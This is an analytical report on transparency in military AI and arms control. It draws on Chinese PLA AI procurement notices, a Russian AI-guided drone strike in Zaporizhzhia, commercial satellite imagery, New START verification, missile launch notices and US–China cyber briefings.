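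Many requests were specific. One described a system for controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Others asked for software to recognise submarines by their sound, work out satellite orbits or find camouflaged people in images.

| Inference | Evidence | Confidence it deserves |
|---|---|---|
| The PLA wants AI for a very wide range of tasks | Requests covering land, sea, air, space and cyber operations | High |
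| Much of this is experimental | Small budgets, and deadlines that were often three to six months away | Fairly high |
| The PLA wants to offset American strengths | Many requests about ships, submarines and satellites, though the researchers did not count requests by task | Moderate |
| The systems work and soldiers use them | None | Unknown |

The confidence ratings are a judgement, and Probasco and colleagues say they can't tell whether the requests led to anything the PLA adopted. Their collection excludes classified documents and contains no requests for major weapons systems, so it may well omit the most important programmes.

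Individual requests can also be ambiguous. The Chinese word for "target" in the space requests may mean only an object to be observed, and an "algorithm" for tracking satellites may be ordinary orbital mechanics with no AI in it. The researchers included such cases when in doubt. They also assumed that requests about the sea had a military or security purpose, although software that tracks fish has much in common with software that tracks submarines. Including doubtful cases is a sensible way to avoid missing relevant requests, but it makes the PLA's AI effort look larger.

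Completed contracts are better evidence than requests, because a supplier has at least agreed to deliver something. An earlier CSET study found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020. Outsiders can study the United States in the same way. CSET compared 300 American military AI contracts with 119 Chinese ones and found that universities held 14% of the Chinese contracts and 3% of the American ones.

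Probasco and colleagues think the PLA, though secretive, published the notices because it wanted bids from commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry, which it could not reach in secret. By deliberately disclosing the notices to Chinese suppliers, it also involuntarily disclosed them to the United States. The notices are no longer online, and the study omits references to individual requests, partly because they are sensitive, so other researchers cannot easily check its interpretation.

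The study recommends that the United States invest in hiding from Chinese sensors but also talk to China about the responsible use of AI in military decisions. Two of its three researchers, McFaul and Bresnick, later used the records to argue for tighter limits on chips in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, as a House committee prepared to discuss a package of bills to tighten them in April 2026. The records are relevant to that debate because some requests were for American-designed chips. They are weaker evidence of China's intentions, since China would want to find American submarines whether it feared them or planned to invade Taiwan.

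### A drone wreck in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit an apartment building near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that operators had sent the drone towards the petrol station but that software on board chose the exact point to hit.

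Ukrainian specialists inferred from several clues that AI was controlling a group of about six Russian drones, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*. The drones had no antennas for remote control, and air-defence officers detected no radio traffic from the group. Each drone carried a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robotics and image recognition. Russia had left the data on the computers unencrypted, so investigators could read the images used for navigation and the code that listed which kinds of object to attack.

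The computer alone would have proved little. As Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* explains, earlier drones generally used AI to keep flying through jamming near the end of an attack, after a pilot had confirmed the target. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20% belief that a drone attacks without such confirmation. If 95% of drones that do so carry a computer like this, but so do 60% of the others, finding one raises that belief only to 28%. If 90% of the drones that attack alone lack a control antenna, compared with 5% of the others, finding no antenna as well raises it to 88%. (The percentages are invented.)

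An earlier Molniya wreck was less conclusive. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes a drone with a camera, a computer and no visible control antenna. Ukrainian observers concluded from this that navigation and targeting might no longer need a person. Investigators had much firmer grounds for that conclusion once they could read the list of targets.

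### Why a wreck rarely settles how a drone was used

In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence examined a new version of the Shahed, a long-range attack drone. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* (2025) reports that it had an infrared camera and a Jetson Orin computer, which the agency said could select targets automatically. But a radio specialist in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia's New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* (2025) thought that a Shahed recovered that month might be guided from far away if other aircraft relayed the signal. The same computer could therefore have assisted a remote pilot or done the pilot's job itself.

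Investigators had stronger evidence of where the drone came from. Its body material and electronics layout pointed to Iranian production, according to Ukrinform's *New deadly Shaheds now fitted with camera, AI*, though some of the changes might mean that Russia and Iran had upgraded it together. A pilot's decision to approve a target usually leaves no such physical evidence.

A drone's operators could also require a pilot's approval on one mission and switch that requirement off for the next, without changing any parts. An antenna in the wreckage does not prove that anyone was in control, because the drone may have lost its signal and attacked alone. A missing antenna is better evidence that no one was controlling the drone during the attack, but a person may still have picked the target before launch.

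Meduza's *NYT* (2026) describes a drone used in Zaporizhzhia as guided entirely by an experimental AI system, although people chose the petrol station and the software chose what to hit there. Because the drone struck a building first, investigators could not confirm from the damage which object it had selected. They also could not tell from the wreckage how often the software chose correctly or who had authorised the tests. The circuit board was stamped "Made in China", but investigators did not learn how Russia obtained the computers.

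Outside assessments of military AI also go out of date quickly. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) described Russia and Ukraine as still racing to develop such drones. Thirteen months later, the Zaporizhzhia drone was running code that chose its own aim point. Wreckage is not always the first sign of autonomous use. Fedorov, by then Ukraine's former defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

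### Private satellites and government secrecy

Governments used to decide whether the public would see evidence of a rival's secret weapons. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, call this the disclosure decision and argue that companies and researchers with satellite images can now make it themselves. They distinguish images that verify or contradict a government's statements from images that reveal something it has not acknowledged.

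*Information Disclosure*, a set of lecture slides by Lin-Greenberg, describes survey experiments on how released images affect public opinion, conducted in January 2020 with 2,067 Americans. In the verification experiment, participants read that the president had announced that a rival was speeding up its nuclear weapons programme and preparing to test a missile that could reach the United States. They then read that the CIA, the satellite company Planet Labs or the Brookings think tank had released images that either supported or contradicted his claim.

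The commercial images changed opinions and could strengthen or weaken the effect of similar government evidence. Participants rated government intelligence as more capable than a commercial firm (3.77 against 3.29 on a five-point scale) but also more politicised (3.16 against 2.89 on a four-point scale). A company's distance from politics may therefore matter more than its weaker reputation for skill.

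Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos expected support for the president's policies to fall when images contradicted his warning, and support for assertive policies to rise when images revealed an unacknowledged activity. Private imagery can therefore calm a crisis when a leader has exaggerated a threat, but it may worsen one when a leader has played a threat down. In 2018 President Trump announced that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat, and within months researchers used commercial images to identify thirteen hidden missile bases.

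The experiments measured what Americans thought, and a rival government may react differently. *Satellites and the Changing Politics of Transparency in World Politics* (Müller, 2023) examined the discovery of new Chinese missile silos in 2021 and the Russian build-up around Ukraine. The satellite images influenced debate in the United States, but China and Russia continued what they were doing. Müller also found that the US government had prompted some of the private research, so Chinese or Russian officials may not regard it as independent.

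Images published by private companies can also leave leaders less time to decide. During the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, the Kennedy administration could keep its photographs secret while it decided what to do. In Good Authority's *Commercial satellites, not U.S. intelligence, revealed China's missile program*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos suggest that Washington may have kept quiet about the Chinese missile silos partly to avoid public pressure for a confrontation. They also say that rivals can lose what the political scientist Austin Carson calls the "backstage", where they can signal to each other without rousing their publics. If a company published pictures of autonomous drones moving towards a border, the neighbour's government might face demands for action before it knew whether the drones were on exercise.

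Governments still have some control over commercial satellite images. *From Imagery to Targeting* (Articles of War, 2026) describes how Planet delayed its images of the region around the Iran war by 96 hours, then by 14 days, and by early April was withholding them indefinitely at the American government's request. Meanwhile, the Chinese company MizarVision published AI-enhanced images of American bases. *When Commercial Satellites Become Wartime Intelligence* (Villanueva, 2026) says American intelligence reportedly believes that Iranian forces used these images to find targets. Ukraine had also asked satellite companies for real-time images to help its armed forces, according to *Boots on the Ground, Eyes in the Sky* (CNAS, 2022). The American government therefore had a good reason to restrict access, but a rival that sees its own bases in the newspapers and not the other side's may conclude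 that openness is being used against it.

### What outside evidence does to official statements

A ministry's own disclosures are more believable when outsiders can check them. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the ministry is benign, and that 90% of benign ministries and 60% of hostile ones would say that all their launchers are far from the border. The statement raises the rival's estimate to 60%. If satellites would expose half of all lies, and the risk of exposure cuts the share of hostile ministries that make the claim to 20%, the same statement raises the estimate to 82%, and to 90% if time passes and no image contradicts it. But satellites cannot verify a promise that a person approves every launch.

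Outside evidence can also embarrass a ministry that has told only part of the truth. In Zaporizhzhia, "our operators select every target area" and "our software selects targets" would both have been accurate. A government that had published only the first statement would look deceitful once investigators read the code, even if its officials considered the statement honest. An enemy will probably capture one of a ministry's drones eventually, so the ministry should describe the human role in enough detail that what investigators find in the wreck does not come as a surprise.

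Some states will react to outside scrutiny by hiding more. Russia could encrypt the computers in its next drones, now that it knows Ukraine has read the last ones. An army whose procurement notices appear in a foreign report could invite bids privately, although it would probably hear from fewer suppliers. Analysts who publish what they find may therefore lose the source, and they have to weigh that risk against the help that publication gives to people under attack. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. Such defences are easier to plan if you know what the software looks for.

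### Decoys and forgeries

A state that knows outsiders are watching can also give them something false to find. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, distinguish between deception that makes an enemy less certain and deception that makes it confident of the wrong thing. James Acton, an expert on nuclear weapons, has suggested that China's silos may be a shell game, in which an attacker cannot tell which ones contain missiles. This would make an attacker less certain, even if satellites photographed every silo.

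Convincing fake evidence about military AI may be very cheap to produce. A ministry that wanted to appear restrained could leave control antennas on drones that no longer use them. If it wanted to appear advanced, it could solder a computer costing a few hundred dollars into drones that fly a preset course, or publish requests for systems it has no plans to buy. Ryan and Singer cite NATO doctrine that the enemy should be able to verify a deception with its own sources, and that reinforcing a belief is easier than changing one. An analyst who already expects autonomous Russian drones would therefore be easier to fool with a planted computer than one who doesn't.

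Forged recordings are another risk. Probasco and colleagues found a PLA request for a system that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library for making deepfakes, including videos with replaced faces. The PLA also asked for software to detect deepfakes. A forged video of a drone hunting civilians could start a crisis, and once people know such forgeries are possible, a government can dismiss a genuine video as fake. Wreckage that several countries can examine is harder to forge or dismiss, though few incidents leave any.

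Misleading public information may fool software more easily than it fools people. Several PLA requests describe systems that would collect news, social media and other public information, predict political events and advise commanders. Probasco and colleagues warn that the United States may have to rethink how it signals to China if China starts using such systems to interpret those signals. An official who understands that a minister's speech was meant for voters might discount it, but a model might not.

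### Do analysts assume the worst?

A cautious rival may judge a drone by the most dangerous program its hardware could run, but the evidence that analysts do this is mixed. Probasco and colleagues included doubtful cases but stressed that the budgets were small and that the PLA probably had low expectations of each project. The Institute for the Study of War cautiously said that the military AI revolution had not arrived. Observers of the earlier Molniya wreck only suspected autonomy, and later finds supported their suspicion.

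Military planners have a stronger reason to prepare for the worst case even when they do not believe it is true, because being caught unprepared may do far more harm than protecting a city unnecessarily. Finding a Jetson Orin computer module in the wreckage may be enough to make them take precautions, even though they think human control is more likely.

The drones' owner will see the preparations and may take them as hostile. The harm this does depends on the kind of preparation. Zaporizhzhia has put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting, which threatens nobody. A government that responded to the same chip by planning to bomb the drone factories at the start of a crisis would give its rival a good reason to launch first.

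## What the record of nuclear transparency shows

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of rivals telling each other about their forces. States have exchanged data that inspectors could check, published unverified stockpile sizes, and warned each other before firing missiles.

| Practice | What states disclosed | Who reciprocated | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges under the New START treaty | Numbers and locations of missiles and bombers, and the warheads on each missile | The United States and Russia, until 2023 | Both planned their forces around known limits, but relations still collapsed |
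| Publication of stockpile totals | A single number | Britain, but not Russia or China | Very little among rivals |
| Launch notices and hotlines | When and where a missile will fly | The United States and Russia since 1988, China irregularly | A test is less likely to look like an attack |

### How New START worked

New START took effect in February 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the checks. Every missile carried a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled missile left its Votkinsk factory, so the United States knew when to watch by satellite. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads, so the inspectors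 learned the number without seeing the design.

Each side could make up to ten visits of this kind a year. Suppose a state had put extra warheads on 10% of its missiles and lied about it. Ten random picks would have a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles, and twenty picks over two years would have an 88% chance. If the state had cheated on only 2% of its missiles, ten picks would have an 18% chance. The inspections were therefore good at deterring large-scale cheating but much weaker against small-scale cheating.

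By early 2021 the United States and Russia had made 328 inspections and exchanged 21,727 notifications under New START, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *First New START Data After Extension Shows Compliance*. The treaty allowed them a combined 36 inspections a year, so 328 is almost exactly the maximum for the nine years to April 2020. Inspections stopped that month because of the pandemic and never resumed.

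The data exchanges lasted longer. NTI's *New START Treaty* records that both governments released updated figures on 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The last exchange gave figures as of 1 September 2022, and in it Russia declared 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the treaty's limit.

In February 2023, President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. He and his foreign ministry argued that inspections could help Ukraine attack Russian bases, as NTI's *Whither New START* reports. The concern had some basis, because Ukrainian drones had struck a Russian bomber base two months earlier. But Ukraine destroyed perhaps ten bombers in June 2025, five years after the last inspection, so keeping inspectors out did not protect the aircraft. Russia also made its return conditional on changes in American policy towards Ukraine, which suggests that it was using the treaty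 as leverage. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications, and offered to resume sharing them if Russia did.

### What the United States lost when inspections stopped

American estimates of Russian nuclear forces became less precise after 2023, but they remained usable. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the U.S. State Department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits in 2024. But it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, so it could not certify that Russia was complying. Russia had last declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, so two more would have been a breach.

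The State Department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all doubt about the exact number. It also judged that Russia's violations did not threaten American security. The harm was more political, because officials had to tell Congress whether Russia was complying and could no longer say yes.

Analysts without access to secret intelligence find it harder to estimate Russia's forces. Satellite photographs show about 40 apparently intact silos built for the old SS-18 missile, which can carry ten warheads. The photographs do not show whether the silos still hold missiles, which could change an estimate by 400 warheads. Russia declared 540 deployed launchers in 2022, which suggests that most of these silos are empty. The declaration is still useful four years later, though it becomes a little less useful each year.

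New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to its limits for another year without verification, and President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the United States never formally replied. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded as many warheads as its missiles and bombers can carry. American officials, who argued about whether Russia was a few warheads over the limit while the treaty was in force, now have to consider the possibility of several hundred extra Russian warheads, even if American satellites are as good as before.

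Some Americans welcomed the end of New START. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) defends Trump's decision not to extend it. According to RFE/RL, a US official named Yeaw complained that the treaty covered only two of six relevant groups of weapons, since it left out shorter-range nuclear weapons and all of China's. Better inspections would not have resolved his complaint, because it was about which weapons the treaty limited.

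### Publishing the size of the stockpile

In May 2010 the United States announced how many nuclear warheads its military had, including those in reserve but excluding retired ones awaiting dismantlement. It has updated the figure several times.

| Year of announcement | Warheads | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5,113 | September 2009 |
| 2014 | 4,804 | September 2013 |
| 2017 | 4,018 | September 2016 |
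| 2018 | 3,822 | September 2017 |
| 2021 | 3,750 | September 2020 |
| 2024 | 3,748 | September 2023 |

The first Trump administration refused to release new warhead figures in 2019 and 2020. The Biden administration published the missing numbers in 2021, and they showed an increase of only 20 warheads, from 3,785 in 2018 to 3,805 in 2019.

Britain announced a ceiling of 225 warheads within weeks of the first American announcement. Russia and China have never published comparable totals. Even America's allies Britain and France have since become more secretive. Britain raised its ceiling in 2021 and stopped publishing how many warheads it keeps ready for use. In March 2026 President Macron said that France would no longer disclose the size of its arsenal, which he also plans to enlarge, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

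The American figures persuaded neither rival to follow, probably for several reasons. Nobody could check them, and Russia learned little from them about the forces it worried about most, such as American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons. The United States also gave up little by publishing them, because an enemy that knows the total still cannot find the submarines. For China, the figures mainly confirmed that the United States had many times more warheads, which is the reason Beijing gives for staying out of arms talks.

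### Launch notices and hotlines

A radar crew that sees an unexpected missile may have only minutes to decide whether it is an attack. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of any long-range ballistic missile test, including the date, launch area and impact area.

This agreement has outlasted almost all the others. In March 2023 Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, appeared to say that Moscow had stopped all missile test warnings, but he corrected himself the next day, according to ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War era deal* (2023). Three years later, a month after New START expired, the United States gave notice of a Minuteman III test and Ryabkov confirmed that the agreement was working, according to B92's *Moscow admits* (2026).

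Each side has a selfish reason to keep giving notice of its missile tests. Even when relations are hostile, it does not want the other side to respond as though it were under attack. The notice also gives away little. Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi (2020), in *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control*, consider the objection that it could tell spies when to watch a test, and conclude that it would add little to what spies can already do.

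Russia has a similar agreement with China, but the United States does not. On 6 July 2026 a Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. China said it had informed the relevant countries in advance. An American official replied that Washington had received only a few hours' notice and too little detail, according to AsiaOne's *US criticises China for short notice ahead of missile test* (2026). A summary in the Los Angeles Times' *China test-launches a ballistic missile in the South Pacific* (2026) stated that Washington had received no notice, but the official's account is more direct. New Zealand also complained that China had told it only hours before firing.

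The notice may have prevented a false alarm, but it did not make anyone less suspicious. Lendon (2026) reports in *China conducts rare submarine-launched ballistic missile test, angering Pacific neighbors* that Australia's foreign minister, Penny Wong, objected that China's military build-up lacked transparency and reassurance about its intent. Even a week's notice of a launch could hardly provide that.

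The following month 41 governments, including the United States, asked all countries to give at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Foreign Ministry, calls for each notice to include the general class of missile and the launch window, area and direction. These details would not reveal how well the missile works.

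A launch notice must also reach the people watching the radar. In January 1995 Russian operators detected a rocket off Norway that resembled an American submarine-launched missile, and the alarm went up to President Yeltsin. It was a scientific rocket studying the northern lights, and Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had apparently not reached the radar crew.

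Hotlines have a similar weakness, since they work only if the other side answers. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to explain the movements of their fleets. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call. Some Chinese strategists argue that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China, because the Americans would expect to defuse any incident by phone.

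China's position may be changing. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that President Xi proposed a crisis communication mechanism for China, Russia and the United States when the three leaders met in Shenzhen in November 2026. The only agreement they announced on nuclear weapons was a promise to hold talks on reducing risks.

### China's case for opacity

China has long argued that only countries with large arsenals can safely disclose how many weapons they have. Suppose China has 130 missiles, an attacker has located 100 of them, and a surprise attack would destroy 95% of those. Thirty-five missiles would survive. If the attacker wrongly believes that China has only 100, it may expect just five to survive and think the attack worth the risk. If it does not know the total, it has to worry about how many it has missed.

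Publishing the true number would help the attacker, who would know that there were 30 more to find and, later, when to stop looking. A country with hundreds of warheads hidden at sea faces less of this problem. Chinese officials add that they are open about what matters most, their intentions, because China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. American officials tend not to find that promise credible.

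The American reply is that secrecy makes planners prepare for the worst. Suppose having one warhead too few is nine times as bad for the United States as having one too many. American planners should then prepare for a number of warheads that they think China has only a 10% chance of exceeding. If they think China has between 350 and 450 warheads, with every number equally likely, they should plan for 440. If China's secrecy widens that range to between 200 and 600, they should plan for 560, which is 120 more, even though the average estimate is 400 in both cases.

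### What the silo fields revealed

In the summer of 2021, American researchers using commercial satellite photographs found two fields of new missile silos in China's western deserts, one with about 120 silos and the other with about 110. A third field brought the total to about 300. Before then, China had roughly twenty silos for long-range missiles.

The discovery showed that China could not hide construction on this scale from private researchers, though it could still hide what the silos contained. If China is playing the shell game that James Acton suggested, with only 100 missiles among 300 silos, an attacker would need 600 warheads to hit each silo twice. On this reading, China gave up secrecy about where the silos are but protects its missiles by concealing which silos hold them.

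The record also gives some support to the American reply. In 2020 the Pentagon expected China's stockpile of nuclear warheads, then in the low 200s, to at least double over the decade. In November 2021 it raised its forecast to at least 1,000 warheads by 2030. In 2023 a congressional commission recommended preparing a larger American arsenal. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, by then a White House official, warned that the United States might need to deploy more weapons if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing. However, the Biden administration did not order an increase.

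Yet some researchers made moderate estimates of China's nuclear growth despite its secrecy. *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control*, which Vaddi co-wrote, described China in December 2020 as "slowly increasing its warhead stockpile", though it noted that some American officials feared China wanted to match the United States. By 2026 China had more than 600 warheads. The moderate estimates were too low, and the officials who had feared a large expansion were closer to the truth.

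The real growth of China's nuclear force alarmed the Americans, as did China's secrecy. If China had announced 300 silos in advance, the Americans would probably still have been alarmed, though China might have been able to explain whether it meant to fill them. The new silos also suggest that China no longer thought secrecy was enough to protect a small force. In *No Losers*, Perkovich lists fear of a pre-emptive American attack, perhaps including cyberattacks, among China's reasons for expanding.

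### Did openness build trust?

During the Cold War, critics joked that arms control was possible only when relations were too good to need it. If they were right, treaties with inspections would coincide with trust because trust made the treaties possible. New START seems to fit, since Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it during an attempt to repair relations. Perkovich replies that restraint and good relations strengthen each other.

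The timing of other agreements is mixed. Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that the superpowers signed SALT I when tensions had eased but negotiated the INF Treaty amid considerable hostility. They argue that states need to expect a benefit from an agreement but don't need to trust each other. This weakens the critics' claim, although relations were improving by the time the INF talks succeeded.

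What states do after signing an agreement is more informative, because good relations at the time of signing cannot explain why they keep exchanging data after relations worsen. New START's inspections continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and in 2018 the United States and Russia both declared that they had met the treaty's limits. Egel and Vaynman add that the Vienna Document, under which European states exchange military information, was still reducing risks in 2021. But the measures that last may be those that reveal the least. During the war in Ukraine, the United States and Russia stopped exchanging treaty data but kept sending the launch notices, which reveal almost nothing about a state's forces.

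The pandemic provides the nearest thing to an experiment on whether regular inspections sustain trust. New START inspections stopped in April 2020 for reasons unrelated to relations between the United States and Russia, and the two countries still extended the treaty for five years in February 2021. In the meantime, the Federation of American Scientists considered notifications and satellites adequate for checking compliance. This suggests that trust did not depend on regular visits, but the test is imperfect because both sides had recent inspection results to rely on and expected the visits to resume.

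Twelve years of exchanges did not persuade American sceptics that Russia was benign. In 2023 members of the House Armed Services Committee called the extension naive and said Russia could not be trusted. However, *The Aftermath* notes that both countries designed their new missiles, submarines and bombers on the assumption that neither would exceed the limits. The exchanges seem to have changed what each side thought it had to prepare for without much changing its view of the other's character.

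Openness can also help a state make its suspicions public. Egel and Vaynman describe how flights under the Open Skies Treaty, which let members photograph each other's territory, helped the United States respond to Russia's actions in Ukraine in 2014. Washington could share the photographs without exposing its own intelligence sources, and what other governments learned from them gave them good reason to trust Russia less.

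### What carries over to military AI

The defence ministry and its rival could apply several of New START's methods to interceptor launchers. They could number the launchers, exchange lists of their locations, and let inspectors pick one site and count its launch tubes without access to the software. The rival would then know how many interceptors it faced but not what their software could recognise, which is not an issue with warheads.

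Warhead deployments also change slowly. Loading more warheads onto America's submarines would take many months, because each submarine would have to return to port. A Russian declaration from 2022 was therefore still useful to American officials in 2024. A list of the software on the ministry's drones could be out of date the next morning. A trained model also has no equivalent of the Votkinsk factory gate, because engineers can copy it to a thousand drones without moving anything a satellite could see.

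Nuclear warheads have no ordinary civilian use, but the interceptor's vision program might contain code that the supplier also sells to car companies. Two hidden warheads matter little when each side has 1,550, which is partly why the State Department could report a possible breach without declaring a danger. A hidden software update, however, could change every interceptor at once.

Launch notices should transfer more easily to military AI. The ministry could tell its neighbour that 50 drones will fly without pilots tomorrow between nine and noon, in a named area at least 20 kilometres from the border. The notice would not reveal how the drones choose their targets. But if the neighbour's air defences are automated, somebody has to enter the warning into the software that controls whether they fire, as well as telling the neighbour's diplomats.

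## What the record of cyber transparency shows

Disclosure can make many cyber weapons useless, because they depend on a flaw in the target's software that the target can then fix. A missile remains just as useful after a rival is told when it will fly. Cyber weapons are also invisible from outside. A satellite can count missile silos, but not the foreign networks that an army's hackers have already entered.

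Hackers also use the same tools for spying, defence and attack. Suppose an army breaks into a neighbour's railway computers to find out whether troops are moving. The access that lets it read the timetable may also let it stop the trains. If the neighbour discovers the intrusion, it cannot tell whether the army meant to spy or attack, and the army may not have decided.

Military AI has all of these features to some degree, which makes cyber operations its closest precedent. The match is not exact, because a cyber weapon depends on a flaw in its target and stops working when the target repairs it. A drone's vision program has flaws of its own, which an enemy can use to defeat it after learning what fools it, and the drone's owner may be unable to repair them.

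### The 2014 briefing in Beijing

In the months before April 2014, American officials briefed Chinese military leaders on how the Pentagon would defend against cyberattacks and when it might use cyber weapons itself, including against China. Sanger (2014) reported that the officials wanted to calm Chinese concern about a plan to more than triple the Pentagon's cyber force, to 6,000 people by the end of 2016. They also hoped China would give a similar briefing about the military units that Washington suspected of hacking American companies. They modeled the briefing on the Cold War talks in which each superpower explained what might lead it to use nuclear weapons.

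China had given no such briefing when the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, arrived in Beijing on 7 April. In a speech there, Hagel said the Pentagon was trying to be more open about its cyber capabilities and its "approach of restraint". But a Pentagon spokesman told The Washington Times (2014) that the briefing had disclosed nothing classified, so a government with aggressive plans could probably have given it just as easily.

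Segal's *What Briefing Chinese Officials on Cyber Really Accomplishes* argues that the briefing had more to do with deterring China than reassuring it. At a retirement ceremony about ten days before the Beijing visit, Hagel said that the United States did not seek to militarise cyberspace, and the head of US Strategic Command spoke of the American ability to deny others the use of cyberspace. Chinese planners could hear both statements, and Segal expected them to look at capabilities more than stated intentions.

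Segal also explains why China was unlikely to become more open in return. Chinese officials believed that strong states use transparency to intimidate weak ones, and that China was behind in cyberspace and needed secrecy to keep an opponent uncertain. China gives much the same reason for hiding its nuclear forces. One Chinese spokesperson compared foreigners who called for more openness about defence spending to someone who tears at your clothes and wants to look inside your underwear.

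The briefing does not seem to have made China less suspicious. When the Pentagon published a new cyber strategy in 2015, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said it would "further escalate tensions and trigger an arms race in cyberspace", according to Defense One's *Here's a Chinese Take on the Pentagon's New Cyber Strategy* (2015). But public complaints are weak evidence of what officials privately believe. China's lack of a reply is also weak evidence, because even a reassured China would have had reasons to protect its secrets. Segal thought the briefings might still make a crisis less dangerous by showing each side how the other would respond to an attack.

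### What the Snowden leak did to American assurances

Hagel spoke less than a year after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), began leaking its secrets. In March 2014, newspapers used Snowden's documents to report that the NSA had spied on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei for years. According to AFP (2014), the agency had gained access to Huawei's email archive, its executives' communications and the secret source code of some products.

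Hagel's promise of restraint may have been sincere. American officials defended spying for national security but accused China of stealing secrets to help companies. Segal notes that the distinction between the two meant little to Chinese officials. The promise could therefore be true as the Americans understood it and still look false in Beijing.

This kind of damage is hard to repair with another statement, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a Chinese official thinks there is a 40% chance that American restraint extends to Chinese companies. Reports like those about Huawei have a 5% chance of appearing if it does and a 50% chance if it does not. After reading the reports, the official should lower the 40% to about 6%. Hagel then promises restraint, which a restrained government would do 90% of the time and an unrestrained one 80%. The official's estimate should rise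 only to about 7%.

A leak can also contain reassuring facts. In June 2013 Snowden revealed a secret presidential directive of October 2012 on offensive cyber operations. *America's New Cyber Strategy* (Demidov and Angmar, 2018) explains that the directive required the president to authorise each such operation. If the White House had published this rule, a rival might have suspected that it was written for foreign readers. Because the government had tried to keep it secret, it was better evidence of how American officials worked. But the directive also showed rivals that the United States was preparing attacks, and the reports of spying probably made a stronger impression than the controls did.

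Segal, an American, judged that the leak had made it much harder for the United States to lecture others about cyberattacks. Nobody appears to have measured its effect on Chinese beliefs, and China was already suspicious before Snowden.

### How Chinese and Russian writers read "defend forward"

In September 2018 the Pentagon published a summary of a new cyber strategy. Under it, American forces would "defend forward" by disrupting hostile activity at its source, even when that activity fell well short of an armed attack. Lyu Jinghua, a retired colonel in the Chinese army, compared the strategy with its two predecessors in *A Chinese Perspective on the Pentagon's Cyber Strategy* (2018). The table is based on that comparison.

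| | 2011 strategy | 2015 strategy | 2018 strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concept | "Active cyber defense" of the Pentagon's own networks | The term is absent, though officials kept using it | "Defending forward" |
| Sources of threat | States, small groups, insiders and suppliers | Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, along with terrorists and criminals | China, Russia, North Korea and Iran only |
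| Language about reducing risks and controlling escalation | Present | Present | Gone |

Lyu concluded that the United States was taking a more offensive position and that other countries would feel less secure and respond in kind, which she called a security dilemma. Part of her evidence was that China had moved to the top of the list of threats and that two phrases had disappeared. The Pentagon may have cut those phrases without much thought, but a rival that keeps the old versions will notice that they are gone.

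The new strategy probably strengthened an existing suspicion. In 2015 Lu Jinghua, a Chinese military scholar who is probably the same person as Lyu, summed up that year's American strategy as deterrence, offence and alliances. Chesney (2018), in *An American Perspective on a Chinese Perspective*, found some of Lyu's questions fair but her overall account "deeply unconvincing", because it treated the American change as unprovoked. In *What Really Matters in 'Defending Forward'?* (2018), Lyu replied by pointing out that Chesney and two other American critics accepted that the policy could cause escalation. Lyu and her critics disagreed mainly about which country was responding to the other.

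Demidov and Angmar, writing in Moscow, read the American documents fairly carefully. They noticed that much of the White House's cyber strategy, published the same month as the Pentagon's, repeated Obama-era policies, and that the Pentagon's was more hawkish. They also noted that the Trump administration had cancelled the 2012 directive, whose controls they knew about because Snowden had leaked it. The national security adviser, John Bolton, made the change plainer by announcing, "We are going to do a lot of things offensively."

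Publication therefore seems to have made these readers better informed and more pessimistic. Demidov and Angmar saw no chance of a broad agreement between Russia and the United States. They thought the most realistic option was for the two militaries to hold occasional secret meetings. There, they might warn each other of cyber operations that could cause accidental damage, or informally agree to leave some satellites and command systems alone.

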